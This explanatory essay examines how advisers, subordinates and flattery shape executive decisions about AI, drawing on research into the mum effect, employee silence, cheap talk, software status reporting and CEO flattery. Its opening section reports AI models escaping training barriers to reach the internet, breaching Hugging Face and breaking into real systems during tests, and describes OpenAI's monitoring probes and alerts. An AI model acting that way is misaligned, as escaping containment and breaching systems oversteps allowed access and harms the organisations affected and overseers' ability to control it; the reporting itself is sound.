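# How advisers and subordinates shape executive decisions about artificial intelligence

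## Which decisions are at stake, and how does information reach the people who make them?

Executive decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) are choices by chief executives, boards and senior managers about building AI systems, releasing them and using them at work. These decision-makers seldom examine the evidence themselves. They rely on what subordinates and advisers tell them and on figures that someone else has selected. A decision can therefore go wrong even when the executive reasons well from that information.

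Some of these decisions fall to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Others fall to any company that uses AI. Five matter here:

- Whether to release a model. OpenAI held back one called GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards, as it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
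- Whether to carry on with a training run or a test. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got past the barriers around it and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.
- Whether to disclose an incident. After OpenAI admitted that an unreleased model of its own had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic said that its models too had broken into real systems during tests, as told in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
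- Whether to adopt AI across a company. Imagine the head of an insurer deciding whether every claims handler will work with an AI assistant.
- Whether to cut jobs because of it. A year later the same person has to decide whether the insurer still needs all those claims handlers.

### Who controls what a leader hears

Information about any of these reaches the top through a handful of channels, and somebody has a hand on each of them.

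| Channel | What it carries | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Line managers | Progress, problems, staff opinion | The managers, whose pay and promotion the leader decides |
| Dashboards | Test scores, usage figures, alerts | The team that picks the measures and sets the alarm levels |
| Safety teams | Risk assessments, recommendations | The executive to whom the team reports |
| The board | Questions, approval, in the last resort dismissal | The directors, who get most of their facts from management |
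| Outside evaluators | Test results, reviews of safety practice | The evaluator writes the findings; the developer grants the access |
| Peers | The views of other executives and investors | Nobody inside the company, though peers have interests of their own |
| Chatbots | Answers on request | The chatbot's developer, and the leader who words the question |

Those listed in the right-hand column often report to the leader, within a level or two. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The group consists of OpenAI staff, whom the April 2025 version of the framework did not name, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.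 In July 2026 OpenAI also put its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger by saying that safety engineers would get a say much earlier in the design and launch of models. Earlier involvement is a real advantage, but the merger also means that the people who assess the risk share a boss with the people who build the product.

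People design dashboards, even though dashboards look more neutral than people do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors its models. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other AI models examine its reasoning and tool use, and a human responder gets an alert when something looks wrong. During the September breach, the alert came within 15 minutes and a responder began to review it three minutes later, faster than a chain of managers could have passed on a warning. OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, and reported an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the breach had occurred. OpenAI designed the system, ran the test and announced the result itself. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but a leader who relies on it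 is relying on the staff who built the system.

The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it relies on him and his staff for most of its information about the company. That reliance contributed to the dispute in which OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

### Good information and independent information

Information quality means how accurate, complete and timely a leader's picture of the situation is. Independent feedback is feedback from someone whose pay, position and sources do not depend on the leader or on the people being judged. A leader can easily get one without the other. An engineer who has spent three months testing a model's ability to hack computers may know more about that ability than anyone else, but her salary, her manager and her access to the model all come from the company that hopes to sell it. A retired judge on an ethics panel may be fully independent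 of the company but know nothing about hacking.

Advisers can bring unwelcome news to an employer they depend on. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from its own evaluation that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks with little human help. OpenAI acted on its employees' finding by pausing the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

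Advisers' independence matters mainly because a leader usually cannot check the quality of their advice directly, so she needs to ask who paid them.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who support and challenge those staff. The third is internal audit, which checks the company's risk management and reports to the board, not to senior management. Internal auditors still draw a company salary, and Schuett concedes that senior management can capture the unit. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent still.

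### How many opinions is a group worth?

Advisers can also be independent of one another. Agreement among eight people is much more convincing if each worked out the answer alone than if all eight read the same memo, and statisticians can measure the difference.

Suppose that each of n advisers estimates some quantity, say the months until a rival releases a comparable model. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error. Over many such questions each adviser's errors average out to zero, and they have the same variance v (the average squared error) for every adviser. The errors of any two advisers have a correlation r, which is 0 when one person's mistake gives no hint of another's and 1 when their errors always match. If the leader takes the plain average of the n estimates, the error of that average has variance

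v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m fully independent advisers the variance would be v / m. Set the two equal, solve for m, and the result is the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be remarkably low. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same expression starting from experts who state probabilities instead of quantities.

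When r = 0.5, eight advisers are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance of each adviser's error is common to the whole group and half is private. Averaging more advisers shrinks the private half towards zero but leaves the common half unchanged, so no number of advisers at r = 0.5 is equivalent to more than 2 independent ones. In general, the limit is 1 / r.

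| Correlation r | 2 advisers | 4 advisers | 8 advisers | 20 advisers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

An unsure executive who asks twelve more people of the same kind moves along a row of this table and gains very little. Asking people of a different kind moves the executive to a higher row.

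*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) argues that panels of less expert but independent judges can beat smarter panels whose members are not independent. By the formula, if eight specialists each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.83. If eight outsiders each have an error variance of 1.5 but their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, their average has an error variance of 0.45, so they are more accurate as a group even though each is less accurate alone.

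The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but it does not look pessimistic. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that had 38 participants on average between 1968 and 2023. They estimated that the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. At the lowest of those values, 38 economists are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Going from one forecaster to five helped far more than going from six to twenty.

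Real advisers differ in skill, and some pairs think more alike than others. Diebold and colleagues proved that the variance formula still holds exactly when averaged over all groups of a given size drawn from a pool, provided v is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by v. The assumption that errors average out to zero is harder to justify. When all advisers share the same bias, averaging eight opinions does not reduce it, so the effective number of opinions, though already low, still overstates the group's accuracy.

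### Where the correlation comes from

The most common source of information is probably the briefing. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available facts plus random noise, and finds that the correlation among the facts is central to how strongly two experts' opinions correlate. In the extreme case, where all the facts rise and fall together, the experts will agree apart from noise, however they weigh the facts. A slide with five risk scores that all derive from one test is close to that extreme. Two directors may disagree about which score deserves more weight even though both are relying on the same measurement.

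Broomell and Budescu describe an older study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. This figure can't be used directly in the formula because it measures correlation between judgements, not between errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Similar training and hearing one another speak also increase the overlap.

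Colleagues read the same internal documents, learn the same methods and depend on the same boss, so they can make the same mistakes. AI models with a common origin also tend to err together. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product labels, found that the errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families. A leader who consults several chatbots instead of several people still faces this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven developers amounted to only 2.18 independent votes in a test.

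Owning shares in the company causes a different problem. If all eight vice-presidents own stock that will rise on the day of a launch, they have the same reason to judge the model ready. Their errors then lean in the same direction, which the formula does not account for.

A leader needs advisers who know something and who learned it in different ways. Low correlation between their judgements is not enough. In Broomell and Budescu's model, random noise in an expert's judgement lowers its correlation with everyone else's, so an adviser who guesses will look independent.

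### Why AI decisions lean so heavily on advice

The head of an AI developer can talk to a new model all afternoon and learn almost nothing about whether it could hack into a bank. Schuett writes that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that the risks are inherently difficult to assess. Executives at companies that only use AI are hardly better informed. *Beware 'AI Think'*, an opinion piece in Corporate Board Member, reports that half of the 600 directors in a Deloitte survey across 57 countries believed they did not understand their company's use of AI. Those directors need good advisers, and may already have them.

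What an executive or director learns about AI soon goes out of date. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, Free Press Journal reported.

The people who can judge the evidence often work for the person who has to decide, and those who don't still need that person's cooperation. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. The best known is METR, a research organisation, which Schuett notes has evaluated models on commission from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Before deploying Astra, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities, and to give outside testers guidance and security measures for the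 tests, according to Help Net Security. External evaluators have their own staff and reputations to protect, but the developer decides which model they see.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Researchers have names for most of the ways information gets distorted or withheld before it reaches a leader. The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news, especially to those with power over them. Employee silence is broader and covers any case in which staff withhold concerns or information that their superiors could use. Ingratiation means winning a superior's favour, chiefly by flattering them and agreeing with their opinions. Sycophancy is a chatbot's similar tendency to agree with or praise its user without good reason. Economists use the term cheap talk when giving advice has no direct downside for the adviser, the listener cannot check the advice, and the two have different interests.

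Two more terms describe problems in groups. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's name for a close group's habit of putting agreement before a realistic look at the alternatives. William H. Whyte had used the word in *Fortune* in 1952, according to Corporate Board Member, twenty years before Janis published his analysis of foreign-policy makers. A hidden profile is a problem whose best answer appears only when the members of a group pool facts that each of them holds alone. By the arithmetic above, a group should benefit when its members have different information, but here they benefit only if they share it.

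The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest corporate backer. Its job was to review models before release.

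## Why does bad news get lost on its way up?

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds a serious fault in a model due for release next week. Four managers stand between her and the chief executive, who would certainly want to know. The warning can get lost on the way even if nobody lies, because one manager puts off an awkward conversation and another's bonus depends on the launch. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied such motives separately, and distinguishing them helps because a remedy for one may not affect the other. A boss who takes bad news kindly makes the conversation easier, but the second manager still has a financial reason to keep quiet.

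### People dislike delivering bad news, even to strangers

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, using MUM as shorthand for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". They wanted to know whether people hold back bad news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude more obvious explanations, such as a history between messenger and recipient, a working relationship, or a reward or punishment for the messenger. Participants were given either good or bad news for someone called Glen, and were more reluctant to pass on the bad news. All but one eventually told him, after he prompted them, as Vaswani (2014) recounts in a blog post. Executives would find it hard to prompt subordinates in the same way, because they seldom know that there is a message to ask for.

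The effect has also turned up outside the laboratory. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The people who found the cards did not know the intended recipients. They returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

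Researchers agree more on whether people are reluctant to share bad news than on why. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls the reluctance a robust finding. In an experiment with 165 pairs of women, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) found it was the same towards close friends as towards strangers, and concluded that messengers were mainly protecting their own image. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, with 309 participants, pointed instead to a private fear of upsetting the recipient. The reluctance in that experiment was the same whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email, which suggests that an online form may not solve the problem.

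### What staff expect to happen if they speak up

Employees may risk their careers by speaking up, whereas the people in those experiments had little to lose. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations make staff withhold information about problems, and that this silence is a feature of the whole organisation as well as of timid individuals. Staff work out together, from what they see and hear, whether it is safe to talk. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, the same researchers describe the resulting beliefs that speaking up will bring trouble and change nothing.

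Morrison and Milliken cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who had felt this way only once in their career, and MBA students don't represent the wider workforce.

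*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) points out that silence can make sense for the employee. A manager who dislikes the message can make the messenger's job impossible. Most of the 40 employees in the study had concerns, including ethical ones, that they had not raised with their supervisors. According to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, the third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. Any harm from speaking up falls on the employee, while most of the benefit goes to the company.

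Staff may stay silent even under a boss who has never punished anyone. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. The first of the four used interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary of the paper, lists five unspoken rules. In plainer words they are:

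- The boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a ready solution before you say anything.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- People who speak up suffer for it.

The rule about solid data probably does the most damage in AI development, where evidence arrives a little at a time. An engineer who has seen a model misbehave twice in a thousand runs has good reason to worry, but no proof and no fix. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives* reports a proposal that people acquire such beliefs early in life. If that is right, a new chief executive has to work from the first day against beliefs that employees learned from parents, teachers and previous bosses.

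### Pay that rewards agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained why employees might agree with the boss even if neither side minds bad news. Suppose a company wants an employee to work hard at finding something out, such as how many months of work a model still needs. It cannot observe his effort and will not learn the truth until long after it has paid his bonus, but it can compare his report with the boss's rough opinion. An employee who has done the work will usually come closer to that opinion than one who has guessed, so it is reasonable to reward him for coming close. But once he has some idea of what the boss thinks, the reward also gives him a reason to shift his report toward that opinion.

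For example, suppose his analysis gives 10 months, and he gathered from a meeting that she is thinking of about 6. Suppose also that his analysis, her opinion and his reading of her opinion each contain an independent error of the same average size, and that he has no other information.

His best estimate of the truth should take some account of her view, because she knows something too. But his impression of her view contains two errors, hers and his own misreading, while his analysis contains only one. He should therefore give his analysis twice the weight, which gives (2 × 10 + 6) / 3, or about 8.7 months. But his pay depends on how well he guesses her opinion. As a guide to her opinion, his impression from the meeting contains only his misreading, while his analysis is off by both his error and hers. The weights therefore swap, and he reports (10 + 2 × 6) / 3, or about 7.3 months. If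 he had known nothing of her opinion, he would have reported 10, and she could have combined that with her own view.

She may now take his 7.3 as independent support for a short timetable, when much of it is her own opinion coming back to her. If several subordinates attended the same meeting, their errors will be correlated with hers and with one another's, and the effective number of opinions drops. (Agreement may also please her and soften her judgement of him, but Prendergast's argument works without that.)

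Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to get honest reports, and that employees' urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed how general this is, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both hard work and the truth out of an employee. Their correction to the theory is fair, but an ordinary annual review, in which a manager gives a rating based on her impression, looks much more like Prendergast's case than theirs. A simpler precaution is for the manager to keep her opinion to herself until she has heard the employee's.

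### Advice from someone who wants a different decision

Many advisers, unlike Prendergast's employee, care what the company decides. When a product chief says a model is ready, the executive has to allow for how much the chief wants to launch it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such unverified claims can convey.

Suppose an AI model's readiness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The leader chooses how widely to release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and her loss is the square of the gap between her decision and the true readiness. The adviser's loss works the same way, except that he wants a decision 0.1 higher than the readiness justifies. Both know this.

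The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the executive believed whatever he said, he would add 0.1 to the true figure. Knowing that, she would subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and the adjustments would never end. He can credibly give a vaguer report, but with a bias of 0.1 only two messages work, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Her best decision is the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the higher. If readiness is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like a decision of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. Below 0.3 he prefers the low message and above it the high one, so he has no reason to lie.

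The same reasoning gives the cut-off c for any bias b. The leader's two decisions are c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and an adviser at the cut-off is indifferent when the decision he wants, c + b, lies halfway between them. That gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1 and zero when b is 0.25. At zero, the adviser always sends the high message, so the leader learns nothing. A third message would not fit at a bias of 0.1, because each interval must be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

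| Adviser's bias | Most messages that can work | Share of the leader's uncertainty (variance) that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% |

When an enthusiast advises a leader, his good news is vaguer than his bad news, because "above 0.3" could describe a model that is barely usable or one that is nearly perfect. His bad news is credible because he would have given good news if he could have accepted the consequences.

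A leader can also listen too little. Lecture notes from Columbia University set out Crawford and Sobel's theorem that if an adviser and a leader can sustain some number of distinct messages, they can also settle into any smaller number, down to a single message that carries no information. If the leader treats everything she hears as salesmanship, the adviser gains nothing by choosing his words carefully, so she is right to ignore them.

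The theory covers opinions like "in my view it's ready", but not a test log that the leader can have someone else check. It also leaves out reputation, since the adviser and the leader talk only once. Both omissions make the results more pessimistic than many real conversations warrant.

### Four managers in a row

These mechanisms operate at every step of a hierarchy, so modest losses multiply. If each of the four managers above the engineer has an 80% chance of passing on a warning, the warning has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the chief executive. For it to arrive 90% of the time, each manager would have to pass it on about 97% of the time.

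Silence therefore gives the chief executive only weak evidence that the model is sound. Suppose she gave a serious fault a 10% chance, the engineer would certainly have noticed it, and nobody raises false alarms. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault, and she hears nothing about 59 of them. She also hears nothing about the 900 sound models, so the chance of a fault, given silence, is 59 / 959, or about 6%.

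| Managers in the chain | Chance that a warning arrives | Chance of a fault after silence (10% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 41% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 26% | 7.6% |

The 0.8 and the independence of the managers' choices are both assumptions. If all four managers belong to the same culture, they will tend to speak up or keep quiet together, and more warnings will get through for the same average reliability. In the extreme case, where all four always do the same thing, 80% of warnings get through. That is only partly reassuring, because the lost warnings are then concentrated in the companies where managers are least willing to speak up.

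Managers can also pass on every warning but tone it down until it no longer sounds serious. If several managers each take a fifth off the seriousness, a problem that the engineer rates at 10 can arrive as a 4. In *Project Status Reports*, Ambler, a software consultant, describes how this happened at one of his clients, a pattern that practitioners call green shifting. The people doing the work reported the project as red, meaning in serious trouble. The project manager changed it to yellow to play safe, and his own manager changed it to green before it reached the chief information officer. This is one consultant's anecdote, but researchers have looked for the same pattern more systematically.

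### Status reports in software projects

Software projects are the closest well-studied parallel to AI development. A project manager regularly tells a senior executive how the work is going, and the executive can't easily check the report, though the project's outcome eventually shows whether it was accurate. Snow and Keil (2002), in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, distinguished between error, where the manager honestly misjudges the status, and bias, where he slants what he believes when he reports it. They called the combined effect distortion, and found in their model that it could be very large and depended heavily on the bias.

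*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Keil and three colleagues, says that a review of the records of 56 experienced project managers found biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. At a ratio of two to one, 40 of every 100 reports would be too optimistic, 20 too pessimistic and 40 unbiased. The 60% figure, which is the one people usually quote, comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*.

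*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), a more technical paper by the same four researchers, describes the finding more cautiously. They write that the 60% came from a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and on the sample of 56 managers, and that it applies to high-risk projects. They also write that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens. So the 60% is best read as an informed estimate. The tendency towards optimism seems more certain than the number itself, though the gloomy reports show that bias can also go the other way.

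Iacovou, Thompson and Smith followed in 2009 with a larger survey, in which 561 project managers described how they had reported to their executives. Optimistically slanted reports tended to be of lower quality, and projects with better reports tended to do better. Managers' slanting varied with the executive's power over them, their trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated with them. A survey of managers' accounts of their own behaviour cannot prove causation. For example, managers who had slanted their reports might well say afterwards that they hadn't trusted the executive.

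Still, the result about power fits the rest of the evidence. Project managers told the researchers that an executive's influence over their future careers strongly affected whether they slanted reports upwards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. They were also less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed. One interviewee said it would be "career suicide, to be honest". Putting a powerful executive in charge of an important project is standard advice, and it brings in money and attention, but it can make the reports worse. In a smaller survey of 91 people who worked on government systems, Anandasivam and Premm found more slanting in projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. A flagship AI launch is likely to be large and important, and the chief executive is often its champion.

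Keil and colleagues got closest to live projects, spending ten months on nine computer projects in one American state's government and conducting 118 interviews with 95 people. An oversight board audited all nine projects and could cut off their funding. When the research began, the board rated eight of them green and one yellow, but the researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine.

Staff mostly withheld bad news rather than lying outright. In one project, they answered only the questions the auditors asked, which they called "self-censoring". Another team met its deadlines by quietly leaving features out. A third reported that work was late without explaining why, and half of the supplier's budget had been paid out by the time the supplier had delivered a tenth of the system. One team did report incomplete work as complete, and moved the unfinished parts into a "phase 2" and a "phase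 3" that the auditors did not look at.

Closer inspection could make this worse. Teams that felt persecuted became more guarded, the auditors took that as a sign of deceit or incompetence and asked for more, and the teams became even more guarded. In the one project with honest reports, staff and auditors had agreed together on what the reports should contain. One example among nine can't prove that this works, but it is easy to try.

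Warnings about dangerous AI might be more likely to reach executives than news of a late payroll system. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that people with a stronger sense of personal morality are more willing to pass on bad news when a defective product could harm others. Staff are also more willing to report a problem when there is too little time left to fix it quietly, and when the fault is somebody else's. By those standards, if our engineer didn't write the faulty code, she is more likely than most to report it a week before release.

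Leaders may not act on a warning even when it reaches them. Many of the auditors the researchers interviewed said that executives played down or ignored their reports. In late March 2013, a consulting firm clearly warned about problems with HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, and some senior White House officials heard about the warning in April. Some members of Congress say they were still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site failed when it launched on 1 October. If a leader acts on four out of five warnings that reach her, the 41% in the example above falls to 33%.

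### Leaders can't read everything

Filtering information is arguably part of a middle manager's job. If each of 5,000 employees wrote one page a week and the chief executive spent two minutes on each, reading them all would take about 167 of the week's 168 hours. Passing everything on does not help either. One of the nine state projects sent the auditors a status report that listed 12 pages of issues but did not record what had become of them, and the auditors judged it inadequate. A manager who stops 20% of the messages he receives may be helping the company, provided he chooses the right ones to stop.

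The cheap-talk example lets us separate the information lost to brevity from the information lost to bias. An adviser who wants exactly what the leader wants, but can choose between only two messages, would split the scale at 0.5, and his report would leave 25% of her uncertainty in place. The adviser with a bias of 0.1 also has two messages, but he splits the scale at 0.3 and leaves 37%. Brevity accounts for 25 of those points, since any honest summary of that length would leave as much uncertainty, and the conflict of interest accounts for the other 12. The leader can't tell the two advisers apart from a single report, because both send one short and truthful message.

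Bias in summaries shows up when someone compares many of them with what later happened. Honest condensing leaves out both good and bad details, so the surprises should be good about as often as they are bad. If nearly all are bad, somebody on the way up is distorting the news or everybody is making the same honest mistake, and the leader needs to correct for it either way. An AI developer could run this comparison on its own release decisions by keeping the risk summaries sent to the chief executive and checking them a few months later against the incidents that followed.

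That takes time, and a leader may want to know sooner. She can decide in advance what must be reported to her, such as any test result above a set threshold, so that a manager has less room to decide case by case. If he still leaves something out, she can ask whether he would have done so had it been favourable. Keil and colleagues define withholding as the deliberate omission of relevant facts, and it is hard to accuse a manager of that if he leaves out minor results whether they are good or bad.

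The most direct check is to show the summary to the person who raised the problem and ask whether it matches what she reported. Our engineer may object that the managers cut four pages to a line, but the line may still be fair. Someone has changed her message, though, if she wrote that the fault should stop the release and the summary lists it as a known issue for the next version.

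## What do flattery and agreement do to a leader's judgement?

Even if the engineer's warning reaches the chief executive, she still has to decide how seriously to take it. That depends partly on how much she trusts her own judgement over other people's. Colleagues who praise her judgement, or exaggerate how much they agree with her, may therefore change how she acts on accurate information. Psychologists count both habits as ingratiation and call the second one opinion conformity.

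For *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed American chief executives about the flattery they received and followed their companies until 2007. The most flattered executives heard about as much bad news as the others about results, competitors and how staff were carrying out the strategy. Flattery seems instead to have affected what they did with the news.

### Counting compliments

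In January 2001 the researchers wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 listed American companies, picked at random from those with sales above $100 million. They left out anyone in the job for less than a year, who might not yet think of the strategy as their own. Replies came from 572 (42%). The analysis covers 451 of them, because the researchers dropped those who left within three years and those about whom too few outside directors answered later questions.

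They also wrote to 7,683 people who were in a position to flatter these executives, and 3,135 replied (41%). This group included the executives' senior managers, outside directors on the boards where the executives sat, and managers at other companies with whom the executives had recently talked. For most chief executives, subordinates were only a small part of the group, and the results held without them. So the flattery that mattered came mostly from peers, whom nobody inside the company controls.

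The colleagues reported that, on average, they had complimented the chief executive 3.64 times in the past year in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight into a strategic issue. They had also agreed with the chief executive's view on such an issue, without fully sharing it, an average of 3.31 times. There were about 13 colleagues for each chief executive who replied, so if the people who ignored the survey flatter as often as those who answered it, each chief executive receives roughly 49 inflated compliments a year, or about one a week.

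The chief executives separately reported how often the same people had complimented them. The two sets of answers matched closely, with an average weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a little odd, because the executives were reporting all compliments, while their colleagues were reporting only exaggerated ones. Taken at face value, the match means that hardly any of the compliments were wholly sincere.

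To measure overconfidence, Park et al. asked each chief executive to compare his or her strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a six-step scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The executive's colleagues rated him or her on the same scale, and overconfidence was the executive's own rating minus the colleagues' average. The colleagues' ratings could be wrong, but they had almost no correlation with the amount of flattery (−0.03), so colleagues did not tend to privately rate heavily flattered executives lower than others.

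### From status to dismissal

The researchers expected chief executives with higher status to receive more flattery. They measured status by things like board seats, elite degrees and membership of exclusive clubs. A well-connected chief executive can recommend people for directorships and influence their pay, so many people compete for his attention and exaggerate their praise to stand out. The survey supported this expectation, and the link between status and flattery was strongest when the colleagues had little status themselves.

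Park and colleagues cite evidence that people readily spot flattery aimed at somebody else but are much less suspicious of flattery aimed at them. When complimented, people search their memories for past successes that confirm the compliment, and they question it even less if they have heard it before from others. Executives are mistaken to trust repeated praise in this way when the people praising them all hope for the same favour.

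Flatterers at this level can also be subtle. In an interview before the survey, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a bad patch. The whole industry had been recovering at the time, which could have been the real reason the company recovered, "but I didn't mention that", the manager said.

The next step was to see what the executives did when their companies performed worse than competitors. The researchers measured strategic change over two years by how much the company altered its spending on such things as advertising, research and equipment, its level of debt, and its mix of products. Executives who overrated themselves made fewer changes, particularly when results were poor. The simple correlations behind the analysis are modest:

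| Pair of measures | Correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Status and flattery received | 0.31 | 10% |
| Flattery received and overrating | 0.24 | 6% |
| Overrating and strategic change | −0.26 | 7% |
| Flattery received and strategic change | −0.29 | 8% |

With 451 executives, correlations of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the difference in overconfidence between chief executives is unrelated to flattery.

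The table also gives reason to doubt the mechanism. If flattery discouraged change only by making executives overrate themselves, the correlation between flattery and change should be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06, but it is −0.29. This check is rough because it ignores measurement error and mixes companies with good and bad results, but it suggests that flattery and inertia are also connected in some other way. A leader whose colleagues all agree with her may never hear a worked-out alternative, or colleagues may find it safer to agree with a leader who clearly won't change her mind.

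Companies that changed less went on to perform worse, and boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives whose companies performed badly. Combining these steps, Park and colleagues estimated that when results were poor, one standard deviation more flattery than average raised the chance of dismissal by 64%. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so this compares a heavily flattered executive with an ordinary one. The increase is relative, so if the ordinary executive had a 10% chance of dismissal, the flattered one would have about a 16% chance. The 64% figure is the least certain in the paper, because it depends on every step and the statistical evidence for the full sequence was much weaker than for the early steps.

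### What the survey can't settle

The researchers couldn't assign flattery at random in a survey, so they had to rule out other explanations one at a time. Measuring flattery before changes in strategy helped them do this for the later links. The timing is weaker evidence that flattery leads executives to overrate themselves, because they rated themselves in the same questionnaire in which they reported the past year's compliments, and conceited leaders might attract flatterers.

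Park and colleagues tested this on 313 executives who had rated themselves in two consecutive years. They got substantially the same results after adjusting for how much each executive had overrated himself or herself the year before. The results also held when they adjusted for narcissism, favourable press coverage and board independence. Favourable press coverage also seemed to make executives cling to their strategies, but that effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for flattery from colleagues.

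Causes that nobody measured could also explain the study's results. For example, a chief executive who has staked her reputation with investors on one plan might hear from colleagues that they like it, rate her own judgement highly, and find the plan very hard to abandon, even if their praise has no effect on her. I think the study makes the causal explanation plausible, but no more than that.

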